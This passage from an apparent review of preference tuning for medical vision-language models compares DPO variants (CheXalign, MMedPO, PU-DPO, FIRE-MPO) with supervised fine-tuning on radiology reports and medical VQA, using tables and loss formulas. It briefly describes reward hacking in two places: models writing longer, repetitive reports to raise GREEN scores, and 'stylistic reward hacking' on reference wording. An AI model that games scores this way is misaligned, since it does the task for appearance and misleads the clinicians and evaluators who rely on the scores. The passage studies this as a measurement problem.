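| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.176 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.195 | 70% |

DPO cut the number of lines with a comparison by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The count relies on keywords such as "stable" and "new", but it matched the experts' count on 135 of 165 reports and was usually too high on the rest. Clinical accuracy stayed about the same, except perhaps at γ = 0.5, where 28 of the 33 reports had a major error, up from 21 before tuning. Most reports had a major error in every version, so the model was still far from usable.

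Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss was necessary, because SFT on the same edited reports hardly reduced the comparisons. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons, leaving an average of 1.17 lines with a comparison in each edited report. After SFT, the model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, so it seems to have imitated its training data quite well. DPO could go further because it learns from the difference between the edited reports and the originals, which averaged 2.95 such lines. SFT might have done much better if GPT-4 had removed more of the comparisons.

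Developers have since tried to remove the cause, as Google did in the pretraining reports for MedGemma 1.5. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 can take the earlier report as input, but in the Seoul comparison by Lim and colleagues, it still often wrote statements that a single X-ray could not support.

### Letting an automatic score choose

Editing works only for errors that the developers have identified in advance. *CheXalign* (Hein et al.) is more general. The model writes four reports for each example, and an automatic judge scores each one against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring report becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. Examples where all four reports get the same score are dropped, which happened to 1.6% of examples when GREEN judged CheXagent's reports.

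The judge compares text with text and never receives the X-ray. This avoids relying on another model that may read images badly, but makes the radiologist's report the only standard of truth.

The table shows results for DPO with two judges, GREEN and BERTScore. CheXpert Plus comes from a different hospital, and the team used it only for testing. The last column averages four CheXbert scores on MIMIC-CXR.

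| Model | Judge | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | Length-controlled GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, CheXpert Plus | Length-controlled GREEN, CheXpert Plus | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | No tuning | 0.249 | 0.218 | 0.248 | 0.202 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.322 | 0.222 | 51.4 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.208 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent-2 | No tuning | 0.326 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.304 | 55.1 |
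| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 0.387 | 0.339 | 0.387 | 0.320 | 56.4 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 0.352 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.310 | 55.0 |

Hein and colleagues introduced length-controlled GREEN because their models were raising their scores by writing more. It is

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max\left(\dfrac{\text{words in the draft}}{\text{words in the radiologist's report}},\ 1\right)}$$

A draft with a GREEN score of 0.60 drops to 0.30 if it is twice as long as the radiologist's report, but a draft shorter than the report keeps its score.

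With GREEN as the judge, the chosen reports in CheXagent's training pairs were on average only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. Yet the DPO run with the highest GREEN score produced the repetitive reports described earlier, which were two and a half times as long as before tuning. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. CheXagent-2's chosen reports were 19.3% longer than the rejected ones, but after tuning its reports grew by only 30%, to about the length of the radiologists' own. The length difference in the training pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much longer a model's reports will become.

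The team used the length-controlled score to pick settings for the models in the table, so the worst repetition is already gone. Length still accounts for part of the improvement. For CheXagent with GREEN as the judge, the gain on MIMIC-CXR is 31% by GREEN and 21% by the length-controlled version. On CheXpert Plus, the gains are 30% and 10%.

The length penalty is crude because it treats an extra correct finding the same as a repeated one. It would also work badly with terse references. The radiologists' reports in the Seoul study had a median length of five words, so a correct ten-word draft would typically lose half its score.

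Using GREEN as both judge and metric is also circular, because training a model on pairs chosen using GREEN should raise its GREEN score whether or not the reports become more useful. Hein and colleagues therefore treated CheXbert as the fairer test. With length-controlled DPO and GREEN as the judge, CheXagent's length-controlled GREEN score rose by 32%, but its average CheXbert score only rose from 47.9 to 48.1. Plain DPO with GREEN did better on CheXbert, but not as well as with BERTScore as the judge. The team suspects that the models had over-optimized GREEN. For CheXagent-2, GREEN was the better judge, but most of the changes in the model's CheXbert scores were too small to distinguish from chance.

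CheXbert isn't fully independent either, because it uses the same reference reports and so has the same gaps when a radiologist left something out. A radiologist reviewed the models' reports for only three cases, chosen by the team because they were interesting. In one of them, CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides before DPO and reported them afterward. The new report still described the heart as "stable", although there was no earlier scan for comparison.

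Tuning a model on reports could also have damaged its other skills. Hein and colleagues tested six: recognizing the X-ray view, yes/no image classification, identifying a single disease, identifying several, VQA, and reasoning about an image together with text. With DPO, average accuracy stayed at 76.0% for CheXagent and 82.2% for CheXagent-2, whichever judge the team used. CheXagent-2's VQA accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.5% with GREEN as the judge, but small gains on other skills offset the drop. The lack of overall gain suggests that tuning changed how the models write reports more than how well they interpret X-rays.

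Later projects combine several scores. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the model a set of weights along with the image and trains it to maximize the weighted sum of several rewards. Suppose one draft scores 0.8 on the first reward and 0.4 on the second, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put the first draft ahead, 0.72 to 0.58, while reversing them puts the second ahead, 0.82 to 0.48. A hospital could therefore change the emphasis of its reports by changing the weights, without retraining the model.

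*Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) has the model write reports under different weights and ranks them with radiology metrics. The metrics are supposed to represent radiologists' varying preferences, which is a big assumption given how weakly such metrics agree with radiologists about model-written reports. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) uses no judge and builds contrasting pairs by random sampling.

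### Planted errors and hidden lesions

A model learns little from a preference pair if the rejected response is absurd. *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gallstone in the lung, which a model can reject without looking at the image. Its method tries to make the rejected response medically plausible and uses two kinds of pairs.

In the first kind of preference pair, the reference answer is the chosen response. For the rejected response, the team samples several answers from the model, and GPT-4o picks the one that conflicts most clearly with the reference. If none is wrong enough, GPT-4o writes a false answer.

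As in CoPO, the second kind of preference pair has the same reference answer on both sides but a degraded image on the rejected side. A tool called MedKLIP marks the region that probably contains the disease, and the team adds noise there.

Each pair also gets a weight, *s′*. With *m\** for the image on the rejected side, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMedPO}} = -s' \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid m^*, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid m^*, q)}\right)$$

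For a planted error, *m\** is the original image and *y<sub>r</sub>* is the false answer. For a hidden lesion, *m\** is the noisy image and *y<sub>r</sub>* is the same as *y<sub>c</sub>*.

For planted errors, the weight reflects the clinical relevance of the false answer, which three medical language models take turns scoring. Each accepts the previous score or proposes a new one, until they agree or run out of rounds. For hidden lesions, the weight is MedKLIP's confidence that it found the right region. The team then standardizes the scores and clips them to a fixed range. Below-average scores become negative when standardized, and a negative weight would train the model towards the rejected side of the pair, so the bottom of the range has to be above zero. As a result, all pairs with below-average scores get the same minimum weight.

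Zhu and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Med 1.5. The VQA columns give accuracy on closed questions, and the report columns give ROUGE-L out of 100.

| Training | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray reports | MIMIC-CXR reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 64.0 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| DPO | 62.0 | 64.7 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| MMedPO | 73.1 | 66.5 | 29.5 | 11.1 |
| SFT | 65.6 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 69.5 | 64.3 | 30.0 | 10.4 |
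| SFT, then MMedPO | 75.2 | 67.6 | 30.1 | 13.2 |

MMedPO's reported gains over the best earlier preference-tuning method are 14.2% on VQA and 51.7% on report generation. These are relative gains for a model without SFT on the test datasets, and the baseline scores for report generation were very low. On IU-Xray, MMedPO nearly tripled the ROUGE-L score, but SFT alone raised it almost as much. After SFT, MMedPO's lead over DPO on that dataset was less than 0.2 points. Much of the original gain probably came from learning the wording of the reference reports, so independent re-tests that start from a fine-tuned model are more informative.

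The gain on SLAKE is more convincing, because MMedPO still led DPO by almost six points after SFT. All the published scores for reports measure word overlap, so we can't tell from them whether the model made fewer clinical errors.

The team also tested the parts of the method separately and averaged the scores for each dataset. Weighting the pairs raised the IU-Xray average from 10.95 to 15.66 with planted errors and from 19.30 to 25.00 with hidden lesions. On MIMIC-CXR, it added less than 0.1 points in both cases. Putting the noise on the lesion instead of the whole image added 1.0 point on SLAKE, 0.4 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.1 on the other two datasets. Finding the lesion therefore seems to matter less than the method's design suggests.

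### Letting the model write its own questions

Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Training Large Language and Vision Assistant for Medical Question-Answering*, built preference pairs without reference answers. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, STLLaVA-Med, to both ask and answer questions about medical images. For each of 10,000 images, the model then wrote a question and two different answers. GPT-4o, given the image, scored both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the higher-scoring answer became the chosen one.

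The table compares the model before and after DPO. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 also penalizes extra words. The last column shows how GPT-4o did on the closed questions.

| Benchmark | Recall, open questions | F1, open questions | Accuracy, closed questions | GPT-4o, closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 33.8 → 37.1 | 10.4 → 10.8 | 59.2 → 60.4 | 64.0 |
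| SLAKE | 40.1 → 46.7 | 11.0 → 11.5 | 55.5 → 57.7 | 71.6 |
| PathVQA | 10.4 → 11.9 | 2.7 → 2.7 | 52.1 → 52.9 | 76.0 |

Recall rose much more than F1, as one would expect if the answers mainly got longer. The paper's example fits this explanation. Asked what was abnormal about a spleen, the model correctly mentioned hypodense (dark) lesions both before and after DPO. The later answer also explained what "hypodense" means on a CT scan, but added nothing new about the patient. GPT-4o had instructions to reward detail, so the model may simply have learned to give more of it.

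The judge was also unreliable. GPT-4o got 24% to 36% of the closed questions wrong, depending on the benchmark, so it probably picked the worse answer in some pairs, although comparing two answers can be easier than producing one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and suggest adding a second model or a medical expert. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same approach to LLaVA-Med 1.5, accuracy on closed questions rose by less than half a point on both SLAKE and VQA-RAD. A newer judge than GPT-4o should make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to write longer answers.

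### When the radiologist's report is incomplete

Preference pairs based on reference reports reproduce the radiologist's omissions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these omissions by having two radiologists review X-rays from CheXpert. The original reports didn't mention 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts that the reviewers identified (43.8%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 16 of 142 effusions. Some of these may be false alarms, because the team counted a finding if either reviewer thought it was probably present. But if a finding is visible and the report omits it, a judge such as GREEN will penalize a draft for mentioning it, and preference tuning will then teach the model to leave it out.

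Their method, PU-DPO, is one of the more promising recent approaches. The model writes a report, and an open language model, GPT-OSS 120B, first corrects it using the radiologist's report. It then makes two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that doesn't. Ordinary DPO would choose the version that agrees with the radiologist. PU-DPO (the letters stand for "positive-unlabeled") treats a finding that the radiologist didn't mention as unknown. Its loss is

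$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{mentioned}}[\ell_{\text{mention}}] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{\text{omit}}] - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{mentioned}}[\ell_{\text{omit}}]$$

Here ℓ<sub>mention</sub> is the DPO loss when the chosen version includes the finding, and ℓ<sub>omit</sub> is the loss when the chosen version omits it. The first and third averages cover patients whose report mentions the finding, and the second covers all patients. α is the estimated share of patients who really have the finding.

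Suppose 40 of 100 patients have an enlarged heart but only 25 reports mention it. Ordinary DPO would teach the model to omit the finding for the other 75 patients, 15 of whom have it. In PU-DPO, the second term pushes towards omission for all 100 patients. The third term subtracts that push for the 40 patients who have the finding, using the 25 known cases to represent them, which leaves the push for the 60 who don't.

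Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by deleting the finding from 30% of the positive reports in a set of X-rays with known labels. With ordinary DPO, MedGemma detected 68% of enlarged hearts, compared with 77% when the labels were complete. With PU-DPO it detected 78%, but it also raised more false alarms (13% of normal hearts instead of 9%).

On real MIMIC-CXR data, MedGemma's F1 score for atelectasis was 0.726 before tuning, 0.776 with ordinary DPO and 0.803 with PU-DPO, which adds a correction for omissions. The correction added less for enlarged hearts and effusions. Most of MedGemma's improvement on this dataset therefore came from the edited pairs.

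The correction also assumes that the cases radiologists mention resemble the ones they leave out. That is doubtful, because a mild abnormality is easier to leave out than a severe one. The team found a significant difference between mentioned and omitted cases of enlarged heart, the finding that reports omitted most often. PU-DPO was no better than ordinary DPO at recovering those omitted cases.

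A radiologist then checked 70 of the manufactured pairs. The chosen report was clinically correct in 62 of them (88.6%). Where the original report said the finding was present, only 14 of 20 chosen reports were correct, mainly because the others copied the original's excessive certainty. The radiologist was told not to penalize omissions already in the original report, so the chosen reports are probably less complete than these figures suggest.

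### Preferences from clinicians

Some teams collect clinicians' own preferences, but on a much smaller scale. For *RadPref*, a test set from the *CRIMSON* project, three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two reports for each of 100 cases on a five-point scale, for a total of 600 ratings. For *ClinFusion*, six radiologists looked at the images for 300 cases and ranked four anonymous reports per case on accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. Each ranking gives six pairs, so each criterion yields up to 1,800 pairs, compared with the almost 79,000 that *CheXalign* had for CheXagent.

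Both papers used the ratings for evaluation, not training. The *ClinFusion* radiologists' rankings had an average agreement of 0.665 on a scale from 0 to 1, but agreement varied a lot from case to case, so a single radiologist's choice would be a noisy training label. *CRIMSON* reports that its score matched the radiologists' preferences better than the other automatic measures it tested. Radiologists' time is probably better spent providing a few hundred ratings to select an automatic judge, which then labels the training pairs, than labeling the pairs directly.

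Even small projects can have trouble getting enough time from radiologists. Kobayashi and colleagues enrolled four radiologists to review 332 X-rays for their study of omissions, and only two completed more than five annotations.

Collecting preferences during normal work may be more practical. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes EyeFM, a vision-language model for eye care that lets clinicians give feedback or corrections that can help refine it. In a randomized trial with 668 patients at a Chinese screening center, ophthalmologists who used EyeFM made the correct diagnosis 92.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those who did not. The trial compared using EyeFM with not using it, so it can't show how much the clinicians' feedback contributed.

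When a radiologist corrects a draft report, the corrected version could serve as the chosen report and the original as the rejected one, with little extra work. But if a busy radiologist signs a draft without noticing an error, that error will enter the training data as correct.

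## Does preference tuning reduce errors more than ordinary fine-tuning?

Preference tuning usually raises a medical model's benchmark scores, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same examples often raises them about as much. Some of the best evidence that preference tuning works better than SFT comes from a small expert review, where it clearly reduced severe errors and SFT did not.

### What a comparison with SFT rules out

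In many preference datasets, the chosen response is the reference answer. Training on these pairs gives the model more practice with good answers and also contrasts them with bad ones, so either could explain an improvement in its scores. SFT on the same examples provides only the practice. If SFT raises accuracy by 2 points and DPO raises it by 3, the contrast with bad answers seems to have added about 1 point.

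Samokhin and colleagues argue that their version of DPO makes better use of a dataset than SFT does. Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind of claim, comparing SFT with nine versions of DPO on two older 7-billion-parameter medical models, LLaVA-Med 1.5 and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For each model, they drew 10,000 examples from its original training data and used them both for SFT and to build the preference pairs.

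They also chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for SFT and DPO, and the rate for SFT was 20 times higher. The comparison favors DPO because SFT did not use the rejected answers, some of which GPT-4o wrote. It may also disadvantage DPO, because the published learning-rate search covers only one of the nine versions.

### Benchmark scores

The VQA scores are average accuracies on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. The captions describe 164 images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical exams, and the reports cover 1,031 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4o scored the captions and reports by checking each statement in the reference against the model's text. If a reference has ten statements and the model's text fully supports one, partly supports another and contradicts two, the text scores 15 for completeness (1.5 out of 10) and 20 for contradiction.

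The last four columns of the table are for LLaVA-Med. "NLL" marks versions with the extra SFT term in the loss.

| Training | VQA, HuatuoGPT-Vision | VQA, LLaVA-Med | Captions, completeness | Captions, contradictions | Reports, completeness | Reports, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| SFT | 51.9 | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Planted errors | 53.2 | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
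| Planted errors, NLL | 51.7 | 42.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| Rejected answer from a noisy image | 51.1 | 39.0 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 12.0 |
| Rejected answer from a noisy image, NLL | 52.4 | 40.6 | 9.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers, NLL | 52.7 | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Noise over the whole image | 49.6 | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| Noise on the relevant region | 52.4 | 41.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
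| mDPO | 50.9 | 41.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| MMedPO | 51.8 | 40.1 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

Every version of DPO improved VQA accuracy, but so did SFT. On LLaVA-Med, three versions scored higher than SFT and five scored lower. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, four scored higher and five lower. Only one version, DPO with planted errors and no NLL term, beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. All the trained models scored well below GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, which reached 58.1%.

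The caption results are better for DPO. On both models, seven of the nine DPO versions contradicted fewer reference statements than SFT did. With planted errors, LLaVA-Med's contradiction score was 13.9, compared with 20.4 after SFT, and its completeness was 3.11 points higher than before training. Adding noise to the whole image gave the fewest contradictions, but the captions were also less complete than the original model's, so the model may have avoided some contradictions by saying less.

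On X-ray reports, the same planted-error version of DPO lowered LLaVA-Med's completeness by 4.81 points. SFT, which doesn't use rejected answers, lowered it by 4.87, so the rejected answers probably weren't the main cause. LLaVA-Med's original training examples were mostly conversations about figures from biomedical papers, and more training on such examples may have made it worse at writing radiology reports. The two versions of DPO that improved its report completeness added only 0.3 points to its VQA accuracy. HuatuoGPT-Vision's report completeness changed by less than a point with every method.

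These scores are a weak measure of invented findings. GPT-4o checked only the statements in the reference, so a model could invent a rib fracture without penalty if the reference didn't mention the ribs.

Many of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. When the team trained HuatuoGPT-Vision with SFT for one to five epochs (passes through the data), its accuracy moved between 50% and 52% with no clear trend. *SDR* (2026), a project on report generation, repeated each training run with five random seeds, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. For one small model, the CheXbert F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points after SFT and up to 1.0 after reinforcement learning, so a one-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

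DPO was also easier to overtrain than SFT. A fourth epoch lowered LLaVA-Med's VQA accuracy by three to eight points with all nine versions of DPO, while the SFT model's accuracy stayed at 41%. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy did not generally drop.

### What the experts found

Kim and colleagues also had two people review four versions of LLaVA-Med on 80 cases, half of them captions and half X-ray reports. The reviewers looked for misreadings of the image and rated each one as severe if it could undermine the diagnosis or minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact.

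| Training | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Captions, no error | Reports, severe | Reports, minor | Reports, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 82.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| SFT | 85% | 15% | 0% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 5% |
| DPO, planted errors | 50% | 30% | 20% | 57.5%* | 35%* | 5%* |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 15% | 60%* | 35%* | 2.5%* |

\*The published figures add up to 97.5%.

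DPO with planted errors cut severe errors in captions from 82.5% to 50%, but minor errors rose from 7.5% to 30%. In numbers of captions, 33 of the 40 had a severe error before training and 20 did afterward, while the number with no error rose only from 4 to 8. (The paper's introduction gives 90% as the starting figure for severe errors, but that is the share of captions with any error.)

The team concludes that DPO's gains over SFT are inconsistent. The benchmark scores support this, but the expert review of captions clearly favors DPO. The planted-error version of DPO had a severe-error rate 35 percentage points lower than SFT's, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 54 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 40 captions. On reports, its rate was 20 points lower, with an interval of about 0 to 40. The two models had almost identical completeness scores on reports, which suggests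 that the automatic measure did not capture a difference in error severity.

The review has weaknesses besides its small size. One reviewer was a physician specializing in rehabilitation and the other was a medical student. They mainly compared the model's text with the reference text, so they could have missed errors where the reference had gaps. They agreed closely (a kappa of about 0.9 on 30 responses, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a radiologist might have distinguished minor from severe errors differently. The review also covered only two of the nine versions of DPO and only the weaker of the two base models.

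### Which errors grew after training

The reviewers also counted four basic types of error. The model could mistake the type of image, for example by calling a pathology slide a clinical photograph. It could get a position wrong, such as by confusing left and right. It could name the wrong body part, such as an arm instead of a leg. Or it could be too vague about location, writing "right lung" when the reference specified the right lower lobe. In each table cell, the first number is for the 40 captions and the second is for the 40 reports.

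| Training | Wrong type of image | Wrong side or position | Wrong body part | Location too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 9 |
| SFT | 11 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 12 / 0 | 1 / 24 |
| DPO, planted errors | 5 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 11 / 0 | 1 / 22 |
| MMedPO | 9 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 11 / 0 | 2 / 14 |

After preference tuning, captions named the wrong body part about twice as often, and reports gave vague locations much more often. Both errors also increased after SFT, so the shared training examples are a more likely cause than the preference pairs.

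DPO reduced severe errors in reports, and vagueness does not seem to explain the reduction. A vague statement is less likely to be badly wrong, but the SFT model's reports were just as vague as the DPO model's, and 77.5% of them still had a severe error.

DPO's clearest advantage over SFT was in recognizing the type of image. DPO with planted errors reduced these mistakes in captions from 11 to 5, while SFT left them at 11. On 557 VQA questions involving the type of image, the planted-error model scored 63.6%, compared with 56.2% after SFT and 49.8% before training. On questions about side, body part or precise location, it scored within about a point of SFT. The type of image is the least useful of these for a model to get right, because a hospital's software normally records whether a scan is a CT or an MRI.

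These four types also exclude many errors. The reviewers found errors in 39 of the original model's 40 reports but recorded only 12 errors of these types. The team later built preference pairs around the four types and reported larger gains on VQA.

### Why method papers report larger gains

Zhu and colleagues, who developed MMedPO, reported that it improved LLaVA-Med 1.5 on all ten measures they used. Kim and colleagues trained the same model with their own version of MMedPO. It raised VQA accuracy by 1.4 points, less than supervised fine-tuning did, and reduced the completeness of X-ray reports by five points.

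The training data probably explain much of the gap. Zhu and colleagues trained on examples from the same four datasets they used for testing, so the model could learn from the chosen responses how answers in each dataset are usually worded, as well as what was in the images. Kim and colleagues trained on general medical examples, which makes their evaluation a harder test of whether the benefits carry over to new tasks.

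MMedPO's headline gains are relative to the best earlier preference-tuning method, not to SFT. In the same results, plain DPO scored below SFT on nine of the ten measures. MMedPO scored above SFT on all ten, so the choice of baseline can't explain the whole disagreement.

A model can also score higher on measures of word overlap by changing its style. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that when the chosen responses were reference answers, DPO taught the model to match the references' length without making it more medically accurate. The model got better at telling chosen from rejected responses, apparently by recognizing how the references were written. Zhu and colleagues evaluated reports only with measures that count matching words, and their MIMIC-CXR test used only 200 reports.

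A method can also look strong because the methods it is compared with were poorly tuned. Zhu and colleagues used the same settings across experiments to avoid favoring any method, but different methods may need different settings. In Kim and colleagues' search, SFT scored 44% on SLAKE's validation questions with the learning rate they chose and 37% with a rate ten times higher. That seven-point difference is larger than any VQA gain in their main comparison.

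In *CheXalign*, Hein and colleagues compared DPO-trained models with the original CheXagent models, not with models that had received more SFT. Since the chosen responses were the models' own best drafts, a fairer control would be SFT on those drafts alone. Without it, we can't tell how much the rejected drafts contributed. The benefit of DPO was also smaller for the stronger model, CheXagent-2.

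### Tests on other and newer models

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-Vision and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B with several published methods under the same conditions. Plain DPO raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's average score from 61.2 to 64.5 but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 63.2 to 62.7. MMedPO raised the two averages by 5.2 and 1.7 points, respectively. This partly replicates MMedPO's gains, though the team trained and tested on the same datasets and published no SFT result for comparison. The team was also proposing its own method, which had the highest average on both models.

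Kobayashi and colleagues report the most favorable results for DPO. They also tested SFT when they evaluated their correction for incomplete reports. The table gives F1 scores for DPO without that correction. LLaVA-Rad is a specialist model for chest X-rays.

| Model | Test data | Finding | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | CheXpert | Atelectasis | 0.728 | 0.633 | 0.730 |
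| LLaVA-Rad | CheXpert | Enlarged heart | 0.743 | 0.669 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Rad | CheXpert | Pleural effusion | 0.845 | 0.877 | 0.921 |
| MedGemma | CheXpert | Atelectasis | 0.675 | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| MedGemma | CheXpert | Enlarged heart | 0.788 | 0.691 | 0.815 |
| MedGemma | MIMIC-CXR | Atelectasis | 0.726 | 0.488 | 0.776 |

DPO beat SFT in all six rows, by 4 to 29 points on a 100-point scale. But much of that lead came from SFT making the models worse. In five rows, the SFT model scored below the original, and DPO's improvement over the original was never more than eight points.

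One possible explanation is that a model trained to imitate radiologists' reports also learns to leave out the findings they omit. If so, DPO has a real advantage when its pairs are edited versions of the model's own drafts, as they were here. Poorly chosen SFT settings could produce the same pattern. The published confidence intervals don't help to distinguish these explanations because they reflect only the choice of test cases, not how much the results would change if the team retrained the models.

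Gurram's November 2026 experiments on Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, come closest to testing this question on a current model. They compare two ways of training on images in which software has erased a lesion. Gurram trained one version of the model on these images through SFT, with "absent" as the correct answer. The other version had ordinary SFT, then DPO on pairs built from erased lesions. Gurram set the criteria for success before running the tests.

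On datasets that neither version had trained on, the DPO version reported 12.9% of erased lesions as present, compared with 20.0% for the SFT version. But it also found only 48.5% of the real lesions, compared with 58.7%, so it would miss about ten more in a group of 100 patients with lesions. The DPO version reported lesions less often but was no better at distinguishing images with a lesion from images without one. A benchmark that counted only invented findings would still favor it.

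Applying DPO after SFT on the erased images didn't help either. On images edited with unfamiliar software, the share of erased lesions that the model reported as present rose from 16.3% to 24.4%.

The choice of training images mattered much more than the choice between SFT and DPO. After SFT without edited images, the model denied a lesion or referred the case 28 percentage points more often when the software had erased the lesion than when it had erased a patch elsewhere. After SFT with edited images, the difference was 74 points.

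## Do more precise preferences correct the remaining errors?

Preference tuning works better when the two responses in a pair differ only in a clinical detail, such as "left" instead of "right". But the newest methods built on this idea beat the best earlier ones by less than four points on most benchmarks. One of the tuned models still got almost two-thirds of questions about side and position wrong. The teams that developed the methods reported all the results below, and none of them had clinicians rate the new models' outputs.

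### Which words get the credit

DPO's loss depends on the probability of a whole report. If two reports are worded differently, a model can lower the loss just as well by making a stock phrase like "the image shows" more likely as by making a clinical detail like "left" more likely. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues argue that this is one reason DPO leaves so many clinical errors uncorrected.

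To test this, the team compared three models trained from the same reference model, one with DPO, one with MMedPO, and one with their own method, FIRE-MPO. Each model scored the same radiologists' reports from IU-Xray, and the team calculated how much training had changed each word's log-probability. They added up the changes over medical words and recorded which model had raised the total most. They repeated this for the other words, and then for incorrect versions of the reports, this time recording which model had the lowest total.

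| Words scored | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words, correct reports | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Other words, correct reports | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Medical words, incorrect reports | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Other words, incorrect reports | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

Each percentage is the share of correct reports on which that model won by raising the medical words the most, so three equally good models would each get about 33%. A narrow win counts as much as a large one. DPO's 14% means that one of the other two models raised the medical words more on 86% of the correct reports, not that 14% of DPO's reward went to medical words.

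The incorrect reports came from preference pairs that the team built for FIRE-MPO, which may have given it an advantage on those reports. But it did equally well on the radiologists' own reports, so the diagnosis seems sound. The test can't show whether the model's reports contain fewer errors.

### When the model learns style instead

The team's diagnosis also includes a style shortcut, which they call stylistic reward hacking. When the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own, the model can learn to rank the pairs by style while its medical accuracy stops improving. This is related to the length problem in *CheXalign*, but here the pairs themselves contain the shortcut.

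The team then kept the same loss and changed only how the responses were written. The table gives accuracy for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The first row is calculated from its separate scores on open and closed questions.

| Preference pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| Reference answer against the model's answer | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the references' style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
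| Both in the model's style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Preference tuning added only about one point when the two responses in each pair differed in style. Matching their styles added as many as seven more points. The model's own style worked better on SLAKE, but the references' style did on VQA-RAD, where the answers are very short. Matching the two responses to each other seems to matter most, even if neither sounds like the model.

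### How FIRE-MPO works

FIRE-MPO starts with the model's own answer or draft report. If the text contains an error, another language model replaces the wrong words, and the corrected version becomes the chosen response. If the text is correct, the other model inserts a plausible error to create the rejected response. In reports, the other model can change at most two or three words per sentence.

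The loss then counts only the words that differ. Let Δ(*m*) be the DPO margin for those words with the original image, and Δ(*m̃*) the margin with a copy in which noise hides the relevant region. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta(m)\big) - \gamma \log \sigma\big(-\Delta(\tilde{m})\big) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term favors the correct answer when the model has the original image. The minus sign before Δ(*m̃*) reverses this preference when the model has the noisy image. The team set γ to 0.1, so the reversed preference has a tenth of the weight.

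The last term limits how far the model moves from the reference model, and it works in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + (1 - \lambda) \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

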